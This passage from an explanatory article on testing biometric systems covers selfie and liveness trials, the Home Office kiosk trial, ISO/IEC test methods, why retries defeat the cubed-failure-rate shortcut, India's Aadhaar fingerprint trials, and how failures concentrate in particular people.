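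Harder conditions didn't make every system worse. System B did worst in the office, and system G did well everywhere, so a laboratory figure for G would have held up in all three settings. The drop from seven systems to four in the last column can't be attributed entirely to the absence of staff, because the lamps in the app condition were also warmer in colour and more frontal, and the app cropped faces differently on different phones. Howard and colleagues measured skin tone but published error rates only for the volunteers as a whole, so we don't know whether the dark raised error rates more for people with darker skin, as the physics suggests it would.

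The newest results come from the department's 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. Its selfie-to-document matching test had 16 vendors and 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the 16 systems met all the minimum requirements and five met the stricter goals. Taking and processing the selfie caused no difficulty, but some systems failed when extracting the face from the image of the identity document, and for a couple of vendors those failures were associated with demographic differences. Three systems failed to match more than half of genuine users, and Yevgeniy Sirotin of the test facility thought their configuration might be the cause.

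Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives figures for two designs of liveness detection. Two of the six active systems, which ask the user to perform an action such as turning their head, stayed within the limit for rejecting genuine users. Eight of the 12 passive systems, which only analyse the image, also did so, but only one of the 12 let through few enough fakes. As with matching, a more lenient setting rejects fewer genuine users but lets through more fakes.

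### What the Home Office held constant

In the British trial of November and December 2021, 545 people captured their own biometrics. The Home Office wanted to know whether visitors could enrol themselves without supervision before travelling to the UK. Participants tried 14 kiosks from five suppliers and 13 apps installed on close to 100 phones of eight models. The organizers put up background panels and blinds and controlled the lighting to keep conditions the same throughout.

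Even so, the Home Office reports that success in capturing faces varied by ethnicity, by 5% at the best kiosk and 25% at the worst. All the kiosks stood in the same controlled surroundings, so the difference between them probably comes from their cameras, built-in lights, software or instructions. This fits the rally results, in which the effect of skin reflectance depended on the equipment.

The exact numbers are hard to interpret because the Home Office doesn't define "variation". If it means the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest success rates, chance could account for much of it, because the groups were small. About 44 participants were Black and only about 11 were in the "other" category, where a single failure would lower the success rate by about nine points.

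The controls also left out most of the conditions a traveller would face at home. Nobody in the main trial had to take a selfie by a window at noon, under a single bulb in the evening, or in front of a patterned curtain. Participants had a briefing before they started, and the Home Office concluded that kiosks needed further work before they could run unsupervised. The trial could therefore show that some kiosks work unevenly in good light, but it couldn't put an upper limit on the unevenness in bad light.

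The trial treated time realistically for faces but not for fingerprints. It compared faces with passport photographs, which could be years old, and when a kiosk image failed to match, the cause was often a large change in appearance. It compared fingerprints with prints taken during the trial itself. The face results therefore include some ageing and the fingerprint results almost none, so a buyer shouldn't compare the two as if the tests were equally hard.

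### Testing against a reference condition

ISO/IEC's *Scenario evaluation methodology for user interaction influence in biometric system performance* (2021) describes how to measure the effect of one condition while controlling the rest. The tester first runs a scenario evaluation under a *reference evaluation condition*, with an established setup, then repeats it under at least one *target evaluation condition*, which is identical except for the factor or factors of interest. The difference between the results is the effect of the change.

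The factors can concern the device, the user, or the interaction between them, such as guidance, training and feedback. For the device, the standard gives the example of a reference height of 1.20 metres, with targets of 1 metre and 1.50 metres. Other examples are tilting a sensor that lies flat on a table by 15 or 30 degrees, and comparing a clean sensor with a dirty one.

Here is how a comparison of two heights might turn out for a face camera, with invented numbers of people whom the camera fails to capture:

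| | Camera at 1.20 m | Camera at 1.50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 people standing | 38 (2%) | 19 (1%) |
| 100 wheelchair users | 4 (4%) | 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 42 (2.10%) | 49 (2.45%) |

Raising the camera helps 95% of users but shuts out nearly a third of the other 5%, who use wheelchairs. Yet the change looks almost harmless in the bottom row. Testers using this method can detect the problem only if they recruit enough wheelchair users and report their results separately.

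The standard lets evaluators choose which factors to test, which is difficult because conditions interact. In the dark, System C failed far less often on the Samsung than on another phone, so a tester who dimmed the lights but used only the Samsung would have missed most of the problem. A target condition may combine several factors, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five factors with two settings each give 32 conditions, and volunteers will tolerate only a limited number of tests.

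### The case against realistic conditions

Many testers would object that realism spoils the experiment. If one vendor's kiosk faces a window on a bright Monday and another's on a grey Tuesday, the weather may explain the difference in their results. A second laboratory couldn't repeat the test, and a vendor with a bad result could always blame the conditions that day. ISO/IEC recognize this conflict and distinguish *internal validity*, meaning that only the factors under study caused the differences, from *external validity*, meaning that the results hold for the real application. Improving one can easily weaken the other.

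The objection is right about uncontrolled conditions but has less force against difficult conditions that the tester controls. Howard and colleagues built an enclosure, set the lamps with a light meter and published the range, so another laboratory could build the same dark room. In 2025, Cook and colleagues instead saved the images from kiosk A and ran several detectors on them, so anyone with those images could repeat that part exactly. They had to use kiosk A's images because kiosk B's were missing many of the people it had failed on, which is the usual weakness of a stored collection.

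Tests in fixed, comfortable conditions are best suited to comparing products, but they can also rank them wrongly. In office light, system C had an error rate of 0% on the worst-performing phone, against 1% for system A. In low light, C's rate was 66% and A's was 5%. A repeatable office test would have produced the same ranking every time and misled anyone whose customers take selfies in the evening.

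Part of the objection still holds, because no laboratory can stage every room or buy every phone, and a dark enclosure at 20 lux represents only one kind of badly lit home. Buyers with a fixed site are in a much better position. The warehouse manager can measure the temperature at the staff door in January, find out the heights of the shortest and tallest employees, look up how old the references will be before anyone replaces them, and ask the tester to include those values in the target conditions.

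## Testing what happens when people try again

Even if the manager reproduces January conditions at the staff door, a test that allows only one press can give the wrong forecast. Rejected employees wipe the finger and press again, so the manager needs to know how many are still locked out after the last try the rules allow.

ISO/IEC divide a visit into three levels. A *presentation* is one placement of the finger on the sensor. An *attempt* is one try at recognition, which may take several presentations if the quality check rejects the first image. A *transaction* is the series of attempts that the operator allows. Under a three-try rule, a transaction has one attempt if the employee matches on the first try and three if the employee never matches.

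Products differ in where one attempt ends and the next begins. Some readers keep collecting samples until one matches or the time runs out, and ISO/IEC give this as an example of a single attempt. The single-attempt error rate for such a reader already includes retries that the user never notices, so a second and third try may help less than the buyer expects.

### Why cubing the failure rate goes wrong

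Suppose a test report gives a failure rate of 5% per attempt, and the door allows three tries. It is tempting to multiply:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%

That would leave one person in 8,000 locked out. But multiplying the failure rates works only if the attempts are independent, meaning that someone who has just failed is no more likely than anyone else to fail the next time. A worn fingertip violates this assumption because it is still worn when the person tries again ten seconds later.

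Two invented subgroups, each with 100,000 people, fail 5% of first attempts. In the even group, everyone fails 5% of the time. In the uneven group, 5% of people fail 81% of the time and the rest fail 1% of the time, which gives the same average (0.05 × 81% + 0.95 × 1% = 5%).

| People still rejected | Even group | Uneven group |
|---|---|---|
| After one try | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| After two tries | 250 | 3,290 |
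| After three tries | about 12 | 2,657 |
| Share rejected after three tries | 0.0125% | 2.66% |

The uneven group has more than 200 times as many people left outside, a difference that a test with one attempt per person could not have shown. As long as each person's failure rate stays fixed, cubing the group's average rate can underestimate the share of people who fail all three attempts but never overestimate it. This is because the true share is the average of each person's cubed rate, which is never smaller than the cube of the average rate.

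The uneven 5% could also be mornings instead of people. If the sensor is dirty on one morning in 20, and everyone fails 81% of the time on those mornings, the three-try figure is again 2.66%. (Whether some people are hard to match year after year is a separate question, and it takes repeated visits to answer.)

The failure rate also depends on what the tester counts. In the uneven group, 5% of first attempts and 2.66% of transactions fail, but 10.1% of all attempts fail, because people who are hard to match make more attempts. ISO/IEC warn that rejected users tend to try more often, so a small and unrepresentative group can dominate the results.

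Some operators define success even more generously. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs Aadhaar, the national identity system that links a number to a person's fingerprints and irises. Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent* reports that UIDAI treats an authentication as successful even if it took several attempts on the same day, so someone who gets through on the ninth attempt counts the same as someone who gets through on the first.

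### A formula for people who differ

Statisticians often use the *beta-binomial* model, which lets the failure rate vary smoothly from person to person, because real populations don't divide neatly into people who fail 1% of the time and people who fail 81%. *Evaluation of direct attacks to fingerprint verification systems* (2022) uses it to calculate confidence intervals, because the model allows for correlation between samples from the same person.

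In this model, each person has their own probability of failing an attempt. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. The probability that exactly *x* out of *m* attempts fail is

P(*x* of *m* fail) = C(*m*, *x*) × B(*a* + *x*, *b* + *m* − *x*) / B(*a*, *b*)

where C(*m*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose which *x* attempts fail, and B is a standard function called the beta function. For a person to be left outside, all the attempts must fail, and the formula then reduces to a product. For three tries it is

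P(all three fail) = *a*/(*a* + *b*) × (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) × (*a* + 2)/(*a* + *b* + 2)

The first factor is the average failure rate for one attempt. The second is the probability that someone who has failed once fails again, and the third is the probability that someone who has failed twice fails a third time. The factors get larger from left to right because each round of failures leaves a higher proportion of people who are hard to match.

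The correlation between two attempts by the same person is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). With an average failure rate of 5%, it has this effect:

| Correlation between attempts | Share failing all three |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.0125% |
| 0.1 | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% |
| 0.64 | 2.6% |
| 1 (the same people always fail) | 5% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 makes the true figure 13 times what the shortcut gives. For the uneven group, which has a correlation of 0.64, the formula gives a result close to the actual 2.66%, even though the group consists of only two types of people.

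To estimate *a* and *b*, a tester needs at least two attempts from many of the volunteers. Letting them finish the transaction and counting who gets in takes little extra work, and ISO/IEC require it. ISO/IEC accept that single-attempt results can give a first approximation, but warn that ignoring correlations can make it "quite inaccurate". Testers must therefore measure false rejects and false accepts directly, with as many attempts as the site's rules allow.

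### What changes between one try and the next

Direct measurement also avoids the beta-binomial model's assumption that a person's failure rate stays the same from one try to the next. ISO/IEC note that a first attempt may be more likely to fail than later ones, as people get used to the device or react to a rejection.

Even the shortcut can overestimate repeated failures if people learn between attempts. Suppose 5% of first-time users put their finger in the wrong place, but after a guard shows them where it goes, they fail only 0.5% of the time. Then about one person in 800,000 fails three times in a row, a hundredth of the rate the shortcut gives.

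Theofanos, Micheals and colleagues (2006), in *Does Habituation Affect Fingerprint Quality?*, tested whether practice alone is enough to improve print quality. Over three weeks, volunteers gave prints of both index fingers on their way in and out of a cafeteria. The researchers scored each print with NIST software that predicts how well a print will match. In the first phase, 29 people got no feedback, and an operator decided when to capture the image. Quality went up and down from day to day but showed no trend.

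In the second phase, 28 people saw their score on a gauge and could retake the print as often as they liked. By the end, they generally gave better prints in fewer attempts. The 18–25 age group had little room to improve because their prints were good from the start. People aged 55–65 had given borderline prints in the first phase. In the second, they improved so much that by the middle of the study the older women's prints were the best of all.

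The older participants needed more tries to get a good print, though. The gauge showed that a print was poor but not why, so people couldn't tell whether to move the finger, press harder or do something about dry skin. Many found this frustrating, and many also became competitive.

This study was small and measured image quality, not whether anyone would have got through a door. People in the second phase also chose which image to submit, which would raise the scores even if they learned nothing. The drop in the number of attempts is better evidence that they learned.

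How much people improve with practice also depends on the sensor. *Design and evaluation of the Human-Biometric Sensor Interaction Method* compares two swipe fingerprint sensors, one used with a pushing movement and the other with a pulling movement. Users improved more over repeated visits with the push sensor. A one-day test of that sensor would therefore understate how well regular users eventually do with it, but would be closer to the experience of someone who uses it once a year.

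ISO/IEC allow volunteers to practise straight after enrolment, and advise leaving the practice scores out of the results. Excluding them suits a warehouse, where everyone will soon have pressed the reader hundreds of times, but for a border gate it could remove failures the buyer needs to know about. ISO/IEC also say that several transactions per person are inappropriate when the real users will be unfamiliar with the device.

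Too much testing can make volunteers bored or tired, and they may then become careless or start to experiment. When volunteers try several products in one session, the habits they pick up on one can help or hurt them on the next, so ISO/IEC recommend randomizing the order of the products.

Useful feedback is often missing in the field. A study of India's subsidized food shops, *Aadhaar authentication failure in the public distribution system of Andhra Pradesh*, reports that people failed repeatedly because the error messages did not specify why a fingerprint had failed to match. Someone with flour on her finger could press five times without learning that she should wipe it.

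In the selfie experiment by Howard and colleagues, staff could ask for another picture, so the staff-assisted error rates include a kind of retry. However, those rates don't show how much the extra pictures helped.

Some people don't try again at all. Suppose that in the uneven group, half of the hard-to-match people who fail once then leave. The rejection rate after three tries is 1.4% if the tester discards their visits as incomplete, and 3.4% if the tester counts them as rejected. The rate would be 2.66% if everyone kept trying, so the same behaviour can make the result look better or worse depending on how the tester counts those visits.

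### India's fingerprint trials

The fingerprint trials that UIDAI reported in 2012 show how inaccurate the shortcut can be in practice. The authority ran eight trials over nine months with about 50,000 people. In one part, 3,000 residents tried 27 combinations of scanner and feature-extraction software.

Before the main comparison, staff worked out which of each person's fingers matched best. UIDAI then measured how often the system rejected people with that finger alone and with their two best fingers together, at a false accept rate of one in 10,000. These are the averages for the 14 combinations that UIDAI classed as good:

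| Genuine users rejected | One attempt | Up to three attempts | Shortcut's prediction for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best finger | 4.94% | 2.47% | 0.012% |
| Two best fingers | about 1.5% (estimated) | 0.7% | 0.0003% |

With one finger, success rose from 95.1% on the first attempt to 97.5% after up to three. Retrying halved the rejections, whereas the shortcut would have given a 400-fold reduction, so about 200 times as many people were still rejected as predicted. In the beta-binomial model, this implies a correlation of about 0.62 between attempts, but that figure comes from results averaged over 14 products and may not describe any one of them.

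In its report, UIDAI gives a more hopeful explanation for the improvement, inferring that "the resident learns to place fingers appropriately over multiple attempts", as quoted by Usha Ramanathan, an academic and activist who has studied Aadhaar since 2009. That may well be true, but half of those who failed the first time were still failing at the end.

Ramanathan also quotes slightly different results from the March 2012 report, namely 96.5% success with one best finger and 99.3% with two fingers in up to three attempts. The two-finger figure matches the table, but the one-finger figure is lower than the table's. If the 96.5% is also for three attempts, the shortcut did even worse.

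Using a second finger helped more than pressing the first one again. An estimated 1.5% of people were rejected after one attempt with two fingers, compared with 2.47% after three attempts with one finger. This makes sense, because a cut or a worn patch on one finger doesn't make one on the next finger much more likely.

Choosing the right finger to begin with had an even larger effect. On one scanner, UIDAI measured these rejection rates:

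- right index finger: 17.29%
- right thumb: 13.3%
- the person's best finger: 1.99%

Staff at real counters don't always try another finger when one fails. UIDAI's *Circular No 09 of 2020* says that some operators insisted on the thumb and, after a failure, made several more attempts with the thumb alone. The circular says that any of the ten fingers would do and advises trying another one. Error rates from a laboratory that lets people switch fingers would not predict the results at those counters.

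UIDAI judged 1.87% of trial participants unsuitable for reliable fingerprint authentication even with two fingers, and left them out of its headline accuracy figure. If all of them are counted as rejected, the rejection rate for two fingers and three attempts rises from 0.7% to 2.6%. Most of the rejections then come from people whom retries were not expected to help.

Other choices also made the results more favourable. The 14 good combinations were those with below-average rejection rates, and a village office might own one of the other 13. Residents who tried all those scanners had far more practice than a pensioner who authenticates once a month. Ramanathan objects that the success rate depends on having a good scanner, a good image and the right finger all at once, which seems a fair reading of the results. She also reports that people aged 15 to 60 did best, so the average probably overstates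 how well pensioners would do.

### How many tries to allow

Extra tries also help people who shouldn't get in. Suppose the false match rate is one in 10,000 and every press gives a usable image. If the tries are independent, a stranger's chance of getting in within three tries is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³ = 0.0003, or three in 10,000

For strangers, the shortcut tends to overstate the risk of a false match. If a stranger's finger looks nothing like the stored print, pressing it again barely raises the chance of a match, so three tries usually raise the risk less than threefold. Switching fingers gives the stranger a new chance, as it does the rightful user.

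An impostor who fails can try again. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) calculates the median number of attempts an attacker needs, assuming independent tries. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, an attacker needs about 6,900 tries to have an even chance of matching one particular person. If the warehouse abolished its staff cards and compared every press with 1,000 stored references, about seven tries would give an even chance of matching someone. An attacker who learned from earlier failures could need even fewer.

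Operators therefore limit the number of tries, which mainly locks out people who are hard to match. A lockout after five failures in a row would stop someone who fails 81% of the time on 35% of visits, and someone who fails 1% of the time on one visit in ten billion. Raising the limit to ten would still lock out 0.6% of the uneven group, and would give strangers up to ten times the chance of getting in that they have with one try.

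An operator can instead offset the extra risk with a stricter threshold. To keep a stranger's chance at one in 10,000 over three tries, the false match rate per try has to fall to about one in 30,000. Genuine users then fail more often on each try. Here is one way it could turn out for the uneven group, with invented numbers for the stricter threshold:

| Genuine users rejected | One try, original threshold | Each try, stricter threshold | After three tries, stricter threshold |
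|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to match (95% of people) | 1% | 2% | 0.0008% |
| Hard to match (5% of people) | 81% | 95% | 86% |
| Everyone | 5% | 6.65% | 4.3% |

The overall rate improves, and nearly everyone who used to fail occasionally now gets in. But the people who already failed most of the time are worse off than before, even with two extra tries. The bottom row does not show this difference.

If the threshold stays the same, retries help both groups. Of the people who failed once, three tries let in all 950 who are easy to match and 1,393 of the 4,050 who are hard to match. The remaining 2,657, almost all of them hard to match, will probably have the same trouble tomorrow.

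A buyer can look for this pattern by asking what share of the people who reach each try fail it. The share stays at 5% in the even group but rises from 5% to 66% to 81% in the uneven group. A steep rise means the later tries mostly go to people they don't help much.

The tester should also report each subgroup's rejection rate after the first and last try. A subgroup whose rate barely falls is a cause for concern. A widening ratio between subgroups is not alarming in itself. If everyone in one group fails 2% of the time and everyone in another fails 10%, then after three independent tries 0.0008% and 0.1% are still rejected. The ratio has grown from 5 to 125, but almost everyone in both groups has been accepted.

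Average waiting times don't help here because they leave out anyone who never gets in, even after three tries. ISO/IEC tell testers to take each person's median time over successful transactions only, and then average those medians, to keep unusually long visits from distorting the figure.

A test must also include strangers to show whether a retry policy would let more of them in. India's follow-up scanner test in July 2012 tried 36 product combinations on more than 5,000 residents in Delhi but compared people only with their own references, according to the *Summary of Performance Testing for Authentication Device (Finger Print Scanner) Certification* by STQC, the government's testing body. A test like that can show only how many genuine users another try would let in.

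For people who still fail, another method may help more than a fourth press. An answer to the Parliament of India lists one-time passwords among the alternatives to a fingerprint, and says UIDAI promotes face and iris authentication for people with worn fingerprints. At the warehouse, the manager could enrol a second finger for everyone and give a PIN to those who fail with both. The tester should then try the whole procedure, because if only the day supervisor can issue PINs, a worker who needs one at six in the morning won't be able to get in.

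## Measuring how failures are spread across individuals

Suppose a fingerprint reader rejects a worker three times on Monday, and his supervisor has to let him in. Perhaps his hands were wet and the reader will accept him on Tuesday, or perhaps years of handling cardboard have worn his fingertips smooth and he will need the supervisor every morning. A manager with one day's log can't tell which, and neither can a tester who sees each volunteer only once.

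### Ten mornings per person

A tester can measure how failures are spread across individuals by having the same people return for more tests. ISO/IEC list this as one good reason to collect several transactions per volunteer, and they recommend collecting them on different days where possible, because attempts made minutes apart are correlated.

For each person, the tester divides the number of failures, including the times the reader got no usable image, by the number of transactions. The tester then plots these rates from lowest to highest. ISO/IEC call a histogram of individual error rates useful but don't require one.

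In all three of these invented examples, 100 workers each use the reader on ten mornings, with 50 failures in total. A report that gave only the average would show a 5% failure rate for every example.

| | Everyone equally likely to fail | A mixture | Five people who always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who never failed | 60 | 75 | 95 |
| Failed once | 31 | 20 | 0 |
| Failed two or three times | 9 | 0 | 0 |
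| Failed six times | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Failed ten times | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Share of failures from the worst 5 people | 22% | 60% | 100% |
| Share of failures from the worst 25 people | 70% | 100% | 100% |

Even if every worker has the same 5% chance of failing, a quarter of them end up with 70% of the failures. Some workers are unlucky, and sorting by number of failures puts them all at one end of the plot. A steep plot is therefore weak evidence that some workers are harder to match than others.

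A better check is to sort people by how often they failed on the first five mornings and then count only their failures on the other five. Workers who were just unlucky in the first week will fail about 5% of the time in the second, while the five people in the last column will fail every time.

Ten mornings also give only a rough estimate of any one person's failure rate. Someone who fails 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of no failures in ten mornings.

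Speech transcription provides a real example of an ordered plot. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) tested one transcription system on about five minutes of speech from each of 13 people. The share of words it got wrong ranged from 3% to 32%, with nine speakers between 6% and 8.5%. The average was 9.9%, but ten speakers had lower error rates and the other three had much higher ones. Those three account for roughly half or more of all the errors. Five minutes of speech per person is too little to tell whether the system would do badly on the same three on another day.

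### Goats, lambs and wolves

Speech researchers have long used "sheep" for people whom a system recognizes well and "goats" for people it recognizes badly. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, made these informal categories testable. They defined goats as speakers who are particularly difficult to recognize and who cause a disproportionate share of the misses (false non-matches). They also described lambs, whom other people easily pass as, and wolves, who easily pass as other people. Both cause false matches.

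Doddington and colleagues used data from NIST's 1998 evaluation of speaker recognition systems, which had 500 speakers and 12 participating sites. Telephones can make one speaker look worse than another, so they kept only women, one type of microphone, and test recordings from a different phone number than the speaker had used to enrol. That left 154 speakers and 535 comparisons of a speaker with her own voice model.

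The main goat test covered the 39 speakers with at least five test segments each. It ranked all the scores together, from lowest to highest, and compared the speakers' average ranks, which should be similar if the speakers are all alike. The averages differed by more than chance would produce one time in a hundred, so some of these women consistently scored lower than others against their own voices.

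For the paper's best-known result, Doddington and colleagues then ranked the 39 speakers by how goat-like they were and set the threshold so that the system had 1% misses and 10% false alarms. The most goat-like 25% of speakers produced 75% of the misses.

The 75% figure rests on very few misses. The other 115 speakers supplied at least one comparison each, so the 39 goat-like speakers supplied at most 420 of the 535 comparisons. If 1% of those 420 were misses, there were about four, and 75% of four is three. The ranking and the misses also come from the same scores, so a speaker with a miss was already likely to rank as goat-like. The rank test is much better evidence that speakers differ.

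Doddington and colleagues expected speakers to lie on a continuum, with everybody goat-like to some degree, and thought distinct classes unlikely. They also warned that the differences might come from the phones rather than the speakers, because a person's identity could be correlated with the type of phone she used. A woman who always called on a bad handset would look like a goat even if the handset caused the errors.

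### How many people have fingerprints that are hard to match?

Officials soon had an estimate of how common fingerprint goats are. A 2002 NIST report said in one place that about 2% of the fingers in a US immigration database were too damaged to match, and in another that about 2% of individuals might not be easy to fingerprint. The next year the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, repeated the 2% figure as a fact about the population.

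In *The Myth of Goats*, Hicklin, Watson and Ulery (2005) objected that a failure rate for fingerprints is not a failure rate for people. If 2% of prints fail, it could mean that 2% of people always fail or that everyone fails one time in 50. Only repeated prints from the same people can distinguish these cases, and they knew of only one study that had them. It covered 100 people, most of them manual labourers caught crossing the Mexican border, and two had no ridges left on their fingers. With so small a sample, the true share of such people could have been anywhere from zero to 4.7%.

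For a larger test, Hicklin and colleagues used prints from US-VISIT, the programme that fingerprinted visitors entering the United States. About 6,600 of the 4.2 million visitors in the first half of 2004 had come through at least ten times. The researchers took 6,000 of them, with ten prints of each index finger, and used two of the more accurate matching programs to compare every print with the other nine of the same finger.

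They called a comparison hard to match if its score fell below the threshold that gives a false match rate of 1%. Few operators would set a door's threshold that low, but readers can use the published tables to make the same count at a false match rate of 0.01%. The ranges cover both programs and both fingers.

| Share of the 6,000 people whose own prints scored below the threshold | False match rate of 1% | False match rate of 1 in 10,000 |
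|---|---|---|
| In every comparison | 0% | 0% |
| In at least half of comparisons | 0–0.03% | 0.13–0.22% |
| In at least a quarter | 0.08–0.32% | 0.58–0.82% |
| In at least one | 6.3–6.4% | 11.1–12.8% |

Ten prints make 45 different pairs. One ruined print spoils nine of them, or 20%, while two spoil 17, or 38%. The people in the "quarter" row therefore had roughly two or more bad prints out of ten. Even at the stricter threshold, fewer than one person in 100 was in that row, and nobody failed every time. Hicklin and colleagues concluded that a hard-to-match print is usually due to a problem with that particular image, and that the next print from the same finger will probably be fine.

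### Do the two studies conflict?

The two papers' findings differ less than their titles suggest. Hicklin and colleagues also found that some people are harder to match than others, but objected to the idea that these people are hard to match in absolute terms. Doddington and colleagues had defined goats as people who are difficult to recognize, but had tested whether some people were *more* difficult than others. Someone whose fingerprints score well below average can still be accepted every time.

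Poor image quality did cluster in certain people. If poor prints were spread randomly, fewer than one finger in 100,000 would have had five or more out of ten, but over 1% did. The programs could still match most of those poor prints, and Hicklin and colleagues expected that they would have found more goats (people who are consistently hard to match) with weaker software.

The fingerprint failures were even more concentrated than the voice failures by the measure that made the voice study famous. At the threshold of one in 10,000, about 12% of the travellers produced all of the failures, but most of that 12% failed only occasionally. When failures are rare and each person makes only a few attempts, most people will have no failures, so a small group must account for all of them. A buyer therefore learns more from how often the worst-off people fail than from their share of all failures.

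The fingerprint result may not hold for the warehouse. Frequent visitors to the United States are mostly flight crews and business travellers, and US-VISIT had well-defined quality control. Hicklin and colleagues warned that a population with more manual labourers or elderly people would have more hard-to-match fingerprints. In India, UIDAI judged 1.87% of participants unsuitable. It used a different definition, but the contrast with the US-VISIT result is large enough to take the warning seriously.

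### Person, image, reference or algorithm

Worn fingertips can make somebody fail repeatedly, and so can a bad reference. *Entropy-aware logistic regression for fusion of large-scale speaker recognition systems* (2026) sorted voice recordings by an automatic measure of reliability and found that the error rate followed the less reliable of the two recordings in a comparison, so a good probe can't make up for a poor reference. Enrolling a worker again takes a minute and shows whether the reference caused the failures.

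Whether a system recognizes someone can depend heavily on the image taken that day. In *An Introduction to the Good, the Bad, & the Ugly Face Recognition*, Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues (2011) built three sets of photographs of the same 437 people, with the same number of pictures of each person in every set. All the pictures showed faces from the front and were taken with one model of camera in one academic year. For each person, the researchers put pairs that matched easily in the first set, average pairs in the second and difficult pairs in the third.

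At a false match rate of one in 1,000, a combination of three leading algorithms verified 98% of the pairs in the easy set, 80% in the middle set and 15% in the difficult set. A drop was certain because the researchers had used that combination to choose the pairs. But the rate for a separate algorithm that had no part in the choice also fell, from 64% to 24% to 7%. The design deliberately kept the people the same in all three sets, so the pictures must have made the difference, and the result doesn't show that all people are equally easy to recognize.

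The choice of algorithm also affects who counts as a goat. Paone and Flynn (2011), in *On the consistency of the biometric menagerie for irises and iris matchers*, ran three iris recognition algorithms on the same collection of images. A third of the people were weak users for only one of the three algorithms. Another quarter had one eye in a weak class and the other in a different class. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) found that even changing the settings of a single iris system changed who belonged to which class. Paone (2014), in *Liberating the biometric menagerie through score normalization improvements*, concluded that people change class too often for an operator to use the classes to set individual thresholds.

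The two programs' results agreed more for fingerprints. In the US-VISIT data, 0.6% of comparisons were hard for one program to match and 0.7% for the other, and 0.4% were hard for both.

*Variability in performance across four generations of automatic speaker recognition systems* (Harrington, Hughes and Harrison, 2025) tested systems ranging from an early-2000s design to a recent neural network on 48 British men, with three to seven mobile phone recordings each. It found signs both that some men were persistently hard to recognise and that some recordings were bad. Men who were hard for one generation of systems to recognise tended to be hard for the next, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.80 (where 1 would mean exactly the same order).

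Difficulty that persists from one generation of systems to the next may come from a bad recording rather than the speaker, because every system was tested on the same recordings. Harrington and colleagues found this problem when they looked at individual files. The best system separated 38 of the 48 men perfectly from everyone else. Of the other ten, eight had one problem file out of three, and their two good files matched each other much better.

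The problem files differed from the good ones in various combinations of background noise, distance from the microphone, voice quality and how loudly the man was speaking. Some of these differences could easily recur for the same speaker. For example, a man who always holds the phone away from his mouth will keep producing problem files.

The last two of the ten men had no such file. For each of them, nearly all the trouble came from comparisons with one other man who sounded similar. If the researchers had left out those two similar-sounding men, the last two of the ten would have looked easy to recognize.

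Better technology helped most of the hard speakers, even though their ranking changed little. The oldest system perfectly separated only one man, while the best system perfectly separated 38. The newest design did slightly worse, with 33, possibly because it was trained on telephone-quality speech. A person can therefore stay near the bottom of the ranking while going from frequent failures to almost none.

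Before calling a person hard to match, a tester needs to see failures on several days and against at least two separately captured references, preferably with more than one algorithm. Failures from ten algorithms on the same bad image would count as only one piece of evidence.

### What concentration does to the margin of error

Concentrated failures also make the average itself less certain. ISO/IEC give a formula for the case in which *n* people make *m* attempts each, person *i* fails *a*ᵢ times, and the overall failure rate is *p*:

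variance = [ Σ*a*ᵢ² / (*m*²*n*) − *p*² ] / (*n* − 1)

The standard error, which is the typical distance between a test result and the true rate, is the square root of the variance. Squaring each person's failures gives more weight to people with many failures. One person with ten failures adds 100 to the sum of squares, while ten people with one failure each add 10 in total.

In the warehouse example, *n* is 100, *m* is 10 and *p* is 0.05. If five people account for all 50 failures, the sum is 5 × 10² = 500, so:

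variance = (500 / 10,000 − 0.0025) / 99 = 0.00048

The standard error is then 2.2 percentage points. These are the results for all three patterns:

| | Standard error | Approximate 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally likely to fail | 0.7 points | 3.6% to 6.4% |
| A mixture | 1.3 points | 2.4% to 7.6% |
| Five people who always fail | 2.2 points | 0.7% to 9.3% |

A tester who treats the 1,000 attempts as independent calculates a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, whether or not the same five people account for all the failures. If they do, ten mornings of testing estimate the average failure rate no more precisely than one, because each person's result is the same every morning. The other nine mornings are still useful because the tester needs them to find out that the same five people fail every time.

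ISO/IEC note that people have sometimes misapplied the simple formula by entering the number of attempts instead of the number of people. Their "Rule of 30" can mislead in the same way because it assumes independent attempts. Under the rule, a tester who has seen 30 errors can be 90% confident that the measured error rate is within 30% of the true rate. Fifty failures from five people satisfy the rule, even though the tester has found only five hard-to-match people.

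If a test records no failures in 1,000 independent attempts, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But if the attempts came from only 100 people, and failures tend to come from people who always fail, up to 3% of the population could be such people and the test could still have missed them.

The formula works badly when there are few failures, because it assumes that the possible results follow a bell curve. The lower limit of 0.7% in the last row of the table is therefore only approximate. Testers often use a *bootstrap* instead. A computer draws 100 people at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate using all of each person's attempts. It does this thousands of times, and the spread of the results gives the margin of error.

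*Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) found that bootstrap confidence intervals were too narrow when the false reject rate was close to zero, and that intervals assuming independent attempts were too narrow when the rate was large. If only two people in a test ever failed, no method of calculation can make up for the people the test did not include.

### A weak group or a few weak people

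Suppose the yard crew has 20 members, and over ten mornings they fail 10% of the time, compared with about 1% for the office staff. The manager wants to know whether the reader works badly for yard workers in general. The 10% rate isn't enough to answer this, as two invented crews show.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 12 people fail once, 4 fail twice | 2 people fail ten times |
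| People who never fail | 4 | 18 |
| Overall failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Failure rate of the typical (median) member | 10% | 0% |
| Rate without the two worst-off members | 8.9% | 0% |
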